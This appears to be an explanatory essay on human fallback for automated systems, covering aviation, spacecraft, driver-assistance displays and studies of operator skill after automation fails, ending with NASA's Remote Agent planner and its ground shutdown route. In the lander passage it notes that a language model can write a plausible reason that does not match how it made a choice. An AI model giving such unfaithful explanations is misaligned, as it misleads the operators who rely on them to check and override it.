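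The pitot tubes met stricter standards than certification required, but those standards did not represent the ice crystals found at high altitude. Since 2014, US rules have required new designs to protect pitot tubes and angle of attack sensors against ice crystals. These rules make a repeat less likely, but they address only one of the faults that could affect all the tubes.

### NASA's rule on manual control

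The Air France pilots had working controls but confusing information. NASA's rule on manual control of crewed spacecraft, clause 4.5.1, covers both controls and information. Its rationale explains how much of the automation the crew should be able to bypass.

NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust solution. The crew could use it to fly the spacecraft after failures in the main guidance, navigation or flight control. Guidance computes the path the vehicle should take, navigation computes where it is, and flight control moves the thrusters or other controls to follow that path.

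At a minimum, NASA requires that the crew be able to bypass the automated guidance and send commands directly to the flight control system. They must be able to fly any path that system can fly. A screen offering a choice of three automatically calculated return paths would not meet the rule, because the guidance software that made the error would also have generated the options.

This minimum leaves the command path partly shared, so if the flight control system itself fails, the crew's commands fail too. An independent system would avoid this, but the spacecraft would have to carry it.

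According to a note to the clause, nobody can fly safely or accurately by hand without tools for situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next). The listed tools include telemetry (measurements sent by radio), displays, video, instruments and windows. Engineers have to test them in a cockpit to confirm they are good enough for manual flight.

The tools on this list differ greatly in how independent they are of the automation. A window has no sensor or software to fail, but it is little help in judging speed in empty space. A display may only show the position that the faulty navigation system calculated. The note does not require the tools to be independent, so a spacecraft could have every item on the list and still give its crew the same wrong information through several of them.

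NASA took the clause unchanged from an older set of requirements, which governs the Orion capsule and the rocket that launches it. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) covers other crewed systems for missions beyond low Earth orbit, and NASA based the document's approach on those older requirements.

### Apollo's second opinion

The Apollo lunar module, which carried two astronauts to the Moon's surface, had a main guidance system and a smaller backup called the Abort Guidance System. The backup could not land the spacecraft. It was meant to guide the astronauts back into orbit if the main system failed during the descent, so that the command module could meet them there.

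The backup was designed differently from the main system, an approach called dissimilar redundancy that the Space Shuttle's backup software also used. The main system measured motion with sensors on a platform that gyroscopes held steady as the spacecraft turned. The backup's sensors were fixed to the spacecraft's frame, so its computer had to calculate the effect of each turn. The backup also used a different computer, with software from a different company, and had its own keypad and display.

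If the two systems disagreed, radio stations on Earth could supply a third measurement. They used changes in the frequency of the spacecraft's signal to calculate its speed towards or away from the Earth, without relying on its own motion sensors.

The third source, ground tracking, proved useful on Apollo 11 in July 1969. As the landing began, ground tracking and the main computer gave vertical speeds that differed by about 20 feet per second. The mission rules called for an abort if the difference reached 35. The difference stayed steady, which suggested a wrong starting value, because a failing sensor would probably have made it grow. Flight controllers let the descent continue, and the spacecraft landed safely, several kilometres beyond its target.

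Comparing the two onboard systems would not have reliably revealed this error. They had separate sensors, computers and displays, but the backup normally got its starting position and speed from the main computer, so a mistake in those figures would have affected both.

Ground tracking needed a working radio link and a line of sight to the Earth, so it did not work while the spacecraft was behind the Moon.

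### The collision at Mir

The Russian space station Mir received supplies from uncrewed Progress spacecraft, which normally docked automatically using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Kurs became too expensive for Russia, which began using an existing manual system called TORU instead. With TORU, a cosmonaut inside Mir steered the approaching craft with hand controls while watching video from a camera on its nose.

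On 25 June 1997, Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was using TORU to bring in Progress M-34 as a test, according to SpaceNews' *A frightening moment in the history of manned spaceflight occurred*. The test was meant to show that a human could bring in the spacecraft without the automation, which had not failed.

The Kurs radar, which would normally have measured the craft's distance and closing speed, was off. The television picture had failed in an earlier test that March, and engineers suspected that the radar was interfering with it, so they turned Kurs off to protect the picture, even though this meant losing the range data.

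Tsibliyev had to judge distance mainly from how large Mir looked on his screen, and the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates had a handheld laser rangefinder, but they could not find the Progress through the windows until it was very close. The Progress came in too fast, hit a solar panel and punctured the Spektr module. The crew cut cables to seal the module off, which saved the station but left it with about half its power.

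A little geometry shows why a picture is a poor way to measure speed. An object's apparent size is roughly its width divided by its distance, so as a craft approaches:

growth in apparent size per second = closing speed / distance

When a craft is 300 metres from a station and approaching at 3 metres per second, the station appears to grow by only 1% each second, which is easy to miss on a small screen. At 30 metres, it appears to grow by 10% each second. The danger is then obvious, but only ten seconds remain before impact. If the craft can slow by 0.05 metres per second every second, it needs 90 metres to stop.

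The picture was independent of Kurs and probably good enough for lining up the craft, but it did not replace the measurements Kurs would have supplied. An independent source also has to measure what the operator needs to know, accurately and early enough to act on.

When an uncrewed craft manoeuvres near a crewed one, NASA's current standard requires that the crew be able to monitor its path and send it at least three commands: stop, continue and break away.

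### When a learned system draws the picture

Many cars with driver assistance have a screen that shows the road, nearby vehicles, lane lines and cones as the software has detected them, which can help the driver see what the car is about to do. But if the perception model labels a barrier as open road, the screen will show open road and the planned path will run through the barrier. The displayed road and the path will agree because both come from the same model.

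Raw video avoids this error because it reaches the screen without passing through the perception model, so a person watching it can see the barrier. But the video and the model use the same camera, so glare or mud can affect both the model and the viewer. A driver inside the car can look through the windscreen instead, while a remote operator may have only the video.

Some screens draw the model's outlines over the raw picture so that the operator can compare the two. A barrier without an outline is one the model failed to detect. But bright outlines attract attention, so people may overlook objects that don't have them.

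Written explanations raise the same problem. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, describe an experimental control system for a robotic lander on an icy moon such as Europa. They tested it on a lander with a robotic arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It chooses where to collect a sample as follows:

1. A camera on a mast photographs the ground and measures distances.
2. A vision model divides the picture into separate objects.
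3. Software filters out unsuitable objects.
4. A language model, GPT-4o, ranks the remaining sites and writes a reason for its choice.
5. The arm pushes a cone-shaped probe into the chosen sites and measures the force.
6. If the ground is soft enough, the arm collects a sample with a scoop.

In one example, the explanation gives a site high priority because it may contain minerals altered by water and the material looks loose enough to collect. Touma and colleagues intend such explanations to let operators follow the system's reasoning and override it. The explanations are useful for that. For example, an operator might see that the model had ranked scientific interest above the arm's safety and choose another site.

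The explanation is much less useful for checking what the model saw. If the model has mistaken smooth ice for loose soil, its explanation will probably repeat the error. A language model can also write a plausible reason that does not match how it made the choice. If the vision model or the filter has already removed a good site, the explanation may not mention it.

The probe is a better check because it measures force instead of appearance. If the ground is too hard, the system can reject the site and try another, whatever the language model wrote. But the probe checks only part of the claim, because it cannot show whether the ground contains the minerals. It also tests only the sites that the model picked, so it cannot find a better one elsewhere.

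The system uses the mast camera to choose the site and, after scooping, to confirm that the sample has reached its container, so a camera fault could affect both steps. Weighing the container would be a more independent check.

The same reasoning applies when the check is a second AI model. A model that uses radar does not depend on the same camera as one that uses video, but both may have the same gaps in their training data. If the second model receives only the first model's description of the scene, it can detect contradictions in that description but not omissions.

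### The cost of another source

Every extra source of information adds mass, uses power and can itself fail. Apollo's engineers removed the lunar module's seats to save weight but kept a second guidance system because the astronauts might have needed it to get home. In cars, a second sensor adds to the cost of every vehicle sold, although most owners will never need it.

A second system is also one more thing people can set up incorrectly. On Apollo 10, the rehearsal for the first landing, the crew accidentally left the backup guidance in its automatic mode. The lunar module swung wildly as they prepared to separate its two stages, and the commander brought it back under control by hand.

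More instruments crowd a cockpit, and comparing them takes time. On the experimental lander, the process from taking the picture to confirming the site with the probe took about 8 minutes and 40 seconds. That is acceptable for scooping soil but far too long for a moving vehicle.

Designers can save some of this time by deciding in advance which source takes priority. For example, the procedure for unreliable airspeed directs pilots to turn off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director, and to fly by attitude and thrust. They can then make the aircraft safe without first working out which tube has iced up. The procedure only helps if the pilots realise they need it, and a plain message about conflicting airspeeds would make that easier.

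Another way to save time is to remove readings that the computer has identified as bad. Rule 25.1331 is less strict and requires navigation instruments to show a visible warning if they lose outside data that they need. Without a warning, pilots can mistake a missing reading for a sign that the problem is over. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the computers rejected the angle of attack readings, just as it would have if the aircraft had recovered.

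## Whether the operator can still do the task

An operator can have good information and still lack practice in acting on it. The pilots of Air France 447 had enough working instruments to fly without an airspeed reading, but they lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained in five pages why this keeps happening. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and she wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs roughly like this:

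1. Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation.
3. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the process is probably behaving strangely and needs unusual actions.
4. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand every day.
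5. As the automation improves, takeovers become rarer and the operator gets even less practice.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. For example, if a pilot flies 800 hours a year and has to take over from the autopilot once in 10,000 hours, that happens about once every 12 years. If engineers make the autopilot ten times as reliable, most pilots will retire without ever having had to take over.

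Bainbridge also doubted that people could check the automation properly. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This objection is weaker when a mistake is easy to see. For example, a driver can notice that the car is heading for a row of cones without calculating a steering angle.

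Written procedures help only partly, because they cannot cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, argues that variability in human behaviour is an asset that many safety measures depend on.

### Awareness, vigilance and skill

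Bainbridge's operator can lose three different things, on very different timescales:

| Loss | How quickly it happens | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the current situation | Minutes | A briefing, or time to study the displays |
| Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events | About half an hour | A break or a more active task |
| Skill at controlling the system and diagnosing faults | Months or years | Practice with feedback |

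Awareness includes knowing what to expect next as well as the current readings. According to Bainbridge, people who control a process by hand know what to expect because they remember the predictions and decisions they have made about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in a few seconds must act without this knowledge.

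The evidence on vigilance goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Their attention declined but did not vanish, so Bainbridge's conclusion that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults is too strong. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but that leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

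Manual skill is largely knowing how much to adjust the controls and when. Bainbridge describes experiments in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a beginner again. An operator who is out of practice also has more trouble diagnosing faults, because an odd response might come from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

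Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people retrieve more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

To measure these losses, researchers let people work with automation for a while and then make it fail. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did this in 1995 with a navigation task. Their participants made decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice from written rules, and had more control in some conditions than in others. After the system failed, people who had depended on it heavily were slower to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

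In two experiments with simulated remote-controlled robots, people handled failures worse when automation had been doing more of the work. In 2000 David Kaber and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work between a person and a robot that handled nuclear material. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while everything worked, but people coped better with failures if they had kept part of the job. In 2014 Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok asked 36 people to move a robotic arm on a spacecraft, with automation that helped them choose camera views and steer the arm. When the automation worked, performance improved as it took over more of the later stages of the task, such as deciding and acting. But when the steering or hazard avoidance failed, the people with the most help did much worse.

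A spacecraft life-support simulation gave a less tidy result. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) gave operators an expert system that reasoned from a model of the cabin's air supply, again with no learned model. It offered three levels of support:

- **Low:** a computerised guide to finding the fault.
- **Medium:** an automatic diagnosis, with advice on how to recover.
- **High:** an automatic diagnosis and recovery, which the operator could approve or veto.

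The automated support failed completely in 10% of the trials. When it worked, operators diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort. When it failed, the time they needed to identify a fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, which the researchers had not expected. The operators' use of the displays suggested that this was because those at the high level did not have to carry out the recovery themselves and so had spent more time investigating the faults.

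*Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes a 2001 account of an experiment with the same basic design. In that account, performance suffered at the medium and high levels of automation when the support failed, but held up better at the low level. The two accounts are compatible if the low level was best and the medium level worst. O'Hara and Higgins treat the results as a reason to automate less, while Lorenz and colleagues argue that a high level of automation can help people understand a fault if it frees them to look into it.

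In another life-support simulation, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported in 2008, the automation sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis. Student operators followed it in about half of these cases. This happened about equally often whether the automation only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a response, or carried out the response once the operator approved it. Requiring approval therefore did not ensure that the operator had checked the diagnosis. The study also found some evidence that students whose automation carried out the response had become worse at controlling the system by hand.

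### The routine-failure trade-off

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the automation in each by its degree, which is higher when the machine has more authority and when it handles later stages of the task. A system that chooses and carries out a repair, for example, has a higher degree of automation than one that highlights a possible fault.

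Researchers found that a higher degree of automation improved performance in normal operation but made it worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

According to Wickens and his colleagues, whose explanation O'Hara and Higgins describe, automation improves overall performance by freeing people to attend to other things, but people then know less about the task the machine is doing. When the automation fails, they have to work out what is happening, plan a response and carry it out all at once, so their workload jumps when their awareness is lowest.

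A higher degree of automation can be worth having even if it makes failures worse. Suppose it saves one unit of loss on every successful run but adds 500 units when the automation fails. It is still the better choice if the automation fails less often than about once in 500 runs. Wickens advised designers to take the probability of failure into account in this way. The calculation needs a realistic estimate of how badly people will perform after a failure, but most estimates come from students doing simplified tasks.

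### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that the trade-off might not apply to complex workplaces. In 2020 they reported that they had not found it when they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator.

Professionals might differ from students because they know the plant well, work in crews, and have procedures and alarms that do not depend on any one automated function. A student in an experiment may have learned the whole task that morning, mostly with the automation on. When automation fails in a small part of a large plant, a crew may still have an accurate picture of the rest.

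Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that Jamieson and Skraaning had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in a further reply.

A convincing test would need automation that clearly helps in normal operation and then fails in a way that leaves the crew with substantial work. Otherwise, good performance may only mean the failure was easy to handle. Such tests are hard to run with professionals because few are available and each crew can be surprised only once or twice. Accidents such as Air France 447 show that trained crews can fail badly when automation hands back control, but accidents cannot settle the dispute because investigators rarely study failures that crews handled well.

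For now, the 18 experiments are good evidence of what can happen to people with little experience of a task, so they are more relevant to drivers than to nuclear plant crews. It would be a mistake to apply the size of the effect in a student experiment to an airline cockpit.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots' skills fade at different rates. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these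 tasks.

A larger study found that manual flying skill can fade too. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew an approach to a runway by hand, without the usual guidance bars. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. A long-haul pilot spends many hours in cruise for each landing and often shares the landings with several colleagues. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

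The studies conflict less than they seem to. Casner's pilots could control the aircraft adequately, but they may still have lost some precision, which Haslbeck and Hoermann measured more finely and in many more people. Their comparison is weakened by other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots, such as age and fatigue. But both studies suggest that a pilot's total logged hours are a poor guide to whether they can take over today, because even ten thousand hours may include very few flown by hand.

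### When the fallback pilot is asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots that long flights need. The European regulator EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether these "extended minimum-crew operations" could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. The automation is conventional, and if it fails, the lone pilot has to fly the aircraft and may also have to wake a colleague who knows nothing about the problem.

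People are often groggy after they wake, a state called sleep inertia. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, report that it can last up to 35 minutes and that people judge their own condition poorly. EASA guidance already allows pilots to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes and recommends 20 minutes of recovery before they take control. The proposed periods of solo flying would last two hours or more.

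Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, describe a test with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after little sleep. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other after about an hour because their destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the resting pilot had been awake for about an hour before the fire. The average times from the fire warning were:

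| Action | Resting pilot just woken | Resting pilot awake for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Press the fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Clear the fire warning | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Both groups took about the same time on the urgent actions. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and the researchers say clearing the warning is not time-critical.

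These times do not show that the woken pilots were fit to fly. One of the three decided that he was not fit to act, so the flying pilot did both jobs and checked his own work. A crew can therefore record a normal time even when the second pilot contributes nothing. With a sample of only three, the share of woken pilots who would judge themselves unfit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test may also have been too easy, because all the sleepers with usable recordings woke from light sleep and a fire is very alerting.

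Four of the five pilots who stayed awake reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly dozed off. They were not allowed coffee or snacks, which may have made their fatigue worse. One said that the pilot flying alone might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

A second experiment was about decisions. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator for *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. Each crew handled two emergencies, one with a sick passenger and one with two hydraulic failures. The captain rested outside the cockpit without sleeping and returned about two minutes after the first officer called. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain was not supposed to act or help make decisions.

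In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer changed the destination without waiting for the captain. The full crew later corrected four of those choices. In one case, the first officer had chosen Lisbon without realising that a closed runway direction would mean landing with a strong tailwind. Waiting was also risky. After the hydraulic failures, another first officer was warned to land as soon as possible but kept flying towards Iceland until the captain was available, moving further from airports in Britain and Ireland.

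Captains broke the rule to sit and watch for 15 minutes in five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and six of the nine with the hydraulic failures, often by helping with landing calculations. A rule like this protects the flight from a groggy pilot's mistakes, but it leaves one person with all the work, and crews may ignore it when they most need help.

Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. Rutten and colleagues doubt that a sleeping pilot could reliably wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in 15 seconds.

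They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This falls short of calling the idea unsafe, because manufacturers had not given them details of some of the planned systems. But no available equipment can detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague can, or replace the colleague's checks on decisions. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) add in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* that data from today's long-haul flights with extra pilots cannot predict how alert a pilot would be in such operations. Dharma (2025) reports in *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* that EASA has since suspended its research on the idea.

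### Practising by hand

The most direct remedy for lost skill is to do the task regularly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

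The results from long-haul pilots support regular practice, but they come from comparing groups, not from a trial that gave some pilots more practice. Casner's results suggest that flying by hand is not enough if pilots still rely on the map and flight computer. A useful exercise would also require the pilot to work out where the aircraft is and spot a faulty instrument.

Airlines can schedule this kind of training, but nobody schedules it for private motorists. A new driver who uses automation for most trips may never gain the driving experience that today's drivers have when they take over.

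### Keeping people involved

Designers can leave some decisions to the human to keep them engaged, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Most experiments favour a low or intermediate degree of automation if people have to recover from failures, but Lorenz and colleagues found that the intermediate level was worse than the high one. How people use their attention seems to matter more than the level of automation. An operator who presses a button to approve every suggestion may not be thinking about the fault.

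Involvement can also add work without improving the result. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer's answer.

Another option is adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does during operation, for example by returning a task to the human from time to time. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation with people who were not professional pilots. The participants steered and managed fuel while a computer monitored the engines. In one group, the computer always did the monitoring. Participants in two other groups had to do it themselves for a while, and in one of these groups the computer took the task back only if the person was doing it badly.

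After the period of manual monitoring, people became about 66% better at detecting automation failures. If that is a relative improvement, someone who would have caught 30 out of 100 failures would catch about 50 and still miss the other half. This is a large effect for a simple change, but its size is uncertain because in 2020 O'Hara and Higgins could find no other direct test of how adaptive automation affects the handling of failures.

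Each change of control can cause problems. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment with the video game Tetris in which switching from manual to automatic mode, or back, disrupted players' thinking. In another experiment, with unmanned vehicles, switching harmed performance when people were already busy. A car should therefore hand the steering back to the driver for practice on a quiet, straight road, not at a junction.

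People generally prefer to choose when the switch happens. In a 2013 experiment with a simulated robotic arm, students said that changes they requested gave them more control, and that automatic changes sometimes confused them. But they performed best overall when they could request a change and the system could also make one if their performance dropped. This combination probably works better for practice than for emergencies, when a change triggered by poor performance may come too late.

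### Training for failures and showing what the automation is doing

People trust automation less blindly if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely. The failures have to happen in training because deliberately making a working system fail more often would give operators good reason to distrust it, as Bainbridge points out.

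Displays can help an operator stay aware but cannot replace lost skill. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot did on the ATR-72 near Chicago. She wanted automation to monitor unusual movements and to "fail obviously". Displaying how much the autopilot is compensating would be one way to do this.

The A350 experiment is somewhat encouraging because captains returning to the cockpit rated their own awareness no lower than the first officers rated theirs, although the scores varied widely. Many captains said the aircraft's status pages helped them catch up quickly. But the aircraft had already diagnosed the hydraulic failures, and some crews thought a vaguer fault would be harder to understand. Self-ratings can also be wrong, since people do not know what they have missed.

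Some captains said they could see the aircraft's current state but not what had led to it, including what the first officer had already done. Rutten and colleagues recommend a display that summarises how important readings changed while the pilot was away. For the hydraulic failures, it could show which system failed first and which pumps the first officer had switched off, so the captain would not have to interrupt a busy colleague to ask.

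## Spacecraft crews and ground controllers as the fallback

Ground controllers who take over a problem on a spacecraft have to work out what happened from radio signals that may be many minutes old, whereas a captain returning to the cockpit can ask the first officer. Close to the Earth the delay hardly matters, so controllers can find a fault and send a command to correct it. Further out, the delay can be longer than the time available to respond, and the task then has to stay on board with the crew or, if there is no crew, with the automation.

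### Time to effect and signal delay

Spacecraft engineers call the time between a hazard's occurrence and its effects the "time to effect". A large hole in the cabin wall may give the crew a few minutes, a failed carbon dioxide filter several hours, and a slow propellant leak weeks.

Bayt lists time to effect among the points engineers must address to exempt a part from NASA's failure tolerance rules. If nobody could detect the hazard and react in time, the part itself has to be sturdier. If the plan is to repair it, the crew must be able to finish before the time to effect runs out, with margin, and must have the spare parts, tools, procedures and training on board.

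The ground can be the fallback only if:

time to effect > detection + round-trip signal delay + the ground's decision + time for the command to work

Suppose a cooling pump fails and the electronics will overheat in 30 minutes. The spacecraft takes one minute to detect the failure, the ground team takes ten to diagnose it and choose a command, and the backup pump takes two to bring the temperature under control. That leaves 17 minutes for the signals. Radio travels at about 300,000 km per second, so the results are:

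| Spacecraft near | Distance from Earth | Round-trip delay | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 s | Almost 17 min |
| Mars at its closest | 56 million km | 6.2 min | 10.8 min |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 44.6 min | None (27.6 min too late) |

In this example, ground controllers can help at distances up to about 153 million km, roughly the Earth's distance from the Sun. Mars is closer than that for only part of each 26-month cycle, so the fallback for the same fault could depend on the date.

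Controllers on Earth can still make repairs to a spacecraft when the signal delay is much too long for steering it. A person steering a lunar lander from Earth would see its position 1.3 seconds late, and each correction would take another 1.3 seconds to arrive. At 20 metres per second, the lander would travel 51 metres during the two delays, even if the person reacted instantly.

The link can also disappear. A spacecraft behind the Moon has no direct contact with Earth. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for around two weeks.

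### Ground control that the crew can live without

Clause 4.4.3 of NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft requires that people be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft remotely where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. The clause requires enough radio coverage for these purposes, but not continuous coverage. NASA says the remote operators will probably be in a mission control centre on Earth. They may have to look after the spacecraft while the crew is asleep, busy or in another vehicle.

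Clause 4.3.9, by contrast, requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic be able to operate without communication with Earth. The design therefore cannot depend on ground controllers to keep the crew alive, although they can help.

The rules for deep space make one exception to this independence. Bayt allows a function to depend on Earth if the hazard takes a long time to have an effect and the crew has a vehicle they can leave in. That works better near the Moon, a few days from home, than on the way to Mars. For emergencies and aborts, the goal is for the crew to handle every case without help from Earth.

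Designers must still decide how much of a spacecraft the crew should operate by hand when it is independent of Earth. In its explanation of a neighbouring clause, NASA notes that if a computer can open a valve, the crew could have a switch for it too. But nobody could work the separate valves that meter propellant into an engine, so the crew needs a throttle that moves several valves at once. Some automation therefore usually keeps running after a human takes over.

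The people who take over can also make mistakes. The standard requires that a spacecraft survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after a system has failed. Operators include controllers on the ground, who could send the wrong command to a spacecraft that is already in trouble.

### Safe mode

An uncrewed spacecraft beyond the Moon has no one on board to take over and may be out of contact when something breaks. Its designers solve this by giving the automation a much simpler task, which is to stay alive until the ground can help. A typical safe mode works like this:

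1. **Trigger.** Software detects a condition outside its limits, such as a low battery, a computer restart or an unexpected rotation. Many spacecraft also have a timer that triggers safe mode if no command arrives from Earth for several days, in case the receiver has failed.
2. **Stop.** The spacecraft abandons its planned activities and switches off its instruments and other equipment that it can do without.
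3. **Stabilise.** It turns its solar panels towards the Sun, often with simpler sensors and software than it normally uses, and keeps its temperature within limits.
4. **Call home.** It transmits on an antenna with a wide beam, which does not need precise pointing but carries data slowly.
5. **Diagnosis.** Controllers notice the change at the next radio contact, download the recorded measurements and work out what happened.
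6. **Return to service.** They correct the fault or work around it, then switch equipment back on in stages, checking each one before they go on.

The first four steps may take minutes, while the last two usually take days, partly because the antenna transmits slowly. At 40 bits per second, 100 kilobytes of fault data takes over five and a half hours to arrive. The lost time is often acceptable. A spacecraft that entered safe mode twice a year and needed four days to recover each time would lose about 2% of its working life.

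On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. Its software switched to the backup computer and put the probe in safe mode, which contained the problem until controllers could correct it. Controllers lost contact for more than an hour, and each exchange with the probe took about nine hours because of the signal's travel time. They traced the problem to the timing of commands they had sent, and the probe was collecting science data again on 7 July.

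Safe mode works only when the spacecraft can safely wait. A spacecraft that stops its engine halfway through a burn to enter orbit around a planet may fly past and never come back. For such events, engineers usually turn off some of the safe mode triggers, or program the computer to restart and continue the burn. Similarly, a car cannot safely wait in a live motorway lane.

### An AI planner stalls on Deep Space 1

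In May 1999, NASA gave an AI system control of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the year before to test new technology. The system, called Remote Agent, used planning and reasoning software with no learned model. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine for a set time, and planned how to achieve them.

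*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the main parts of the Remote Agent. A planner produced a schedule, and an executive turned it into commands. A diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of how its parts should work. If a step failed, the executive could try another method or request a repair from the diagnosis program. If neither worked, the executive was supposed to drop the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe state and request a new plan.

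The team tested this with simulated faults, which Remote Agent could not distinguish from real ones. In one, the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on, and the planner had to produce a new schedule with the camera left on.

Ground controllers had a simple way to take back control from Remote Agent. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through a small manager program in the ordinary flight software. When controllers ended the experiment, this program cut off the messages and then shut Remote Agent down. According to Nayak and colleagues, this design was important in persuading the mission's managers that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft. It also meant that a fault inside Remote Agent could not block the command to stop it.

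The ground team needed the fallback on the second day of the Remote Agent experiment. The experiment started at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, and Remote Agent handled a simulated instrument failure correctly. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team detected a problem when Remote Agent had not sent the command to shut down the ion engine as expected, according to the notice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Some parts of the software were still running, but the executive had stopped issuing commands.

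Engineers used telemetry to trace the stall to a timing error. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time without the safeguard that should have stopped them from interfering with each other. With unlucky timing, each could end up waiting for a signal from the other. Neither had crashed, so both would have waited forever.

*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* explains that Remote Agent could request help from people on the ground when it could not solve a problem itself. Such a takeover request is only useful if the system detects the problem. In this case, the ground team noticed it because they knew what the engine should have been doing, which gave them an independent check on the plan.

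The error had not appeared in testing, and the tests could easily have missed it. On one of the most realistic test systems, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks, because the equipment was in demand and could not run faster than real time. They ran many more tests on simpler computers, but the timing on those could differ from the spacecraft's. If, for example, the timing that triggered the error came up once in 5,000 opportunities, and each of the ten realistic tests gave 20 opportunities, the chance of seeing the error in those tests would be about 4%.

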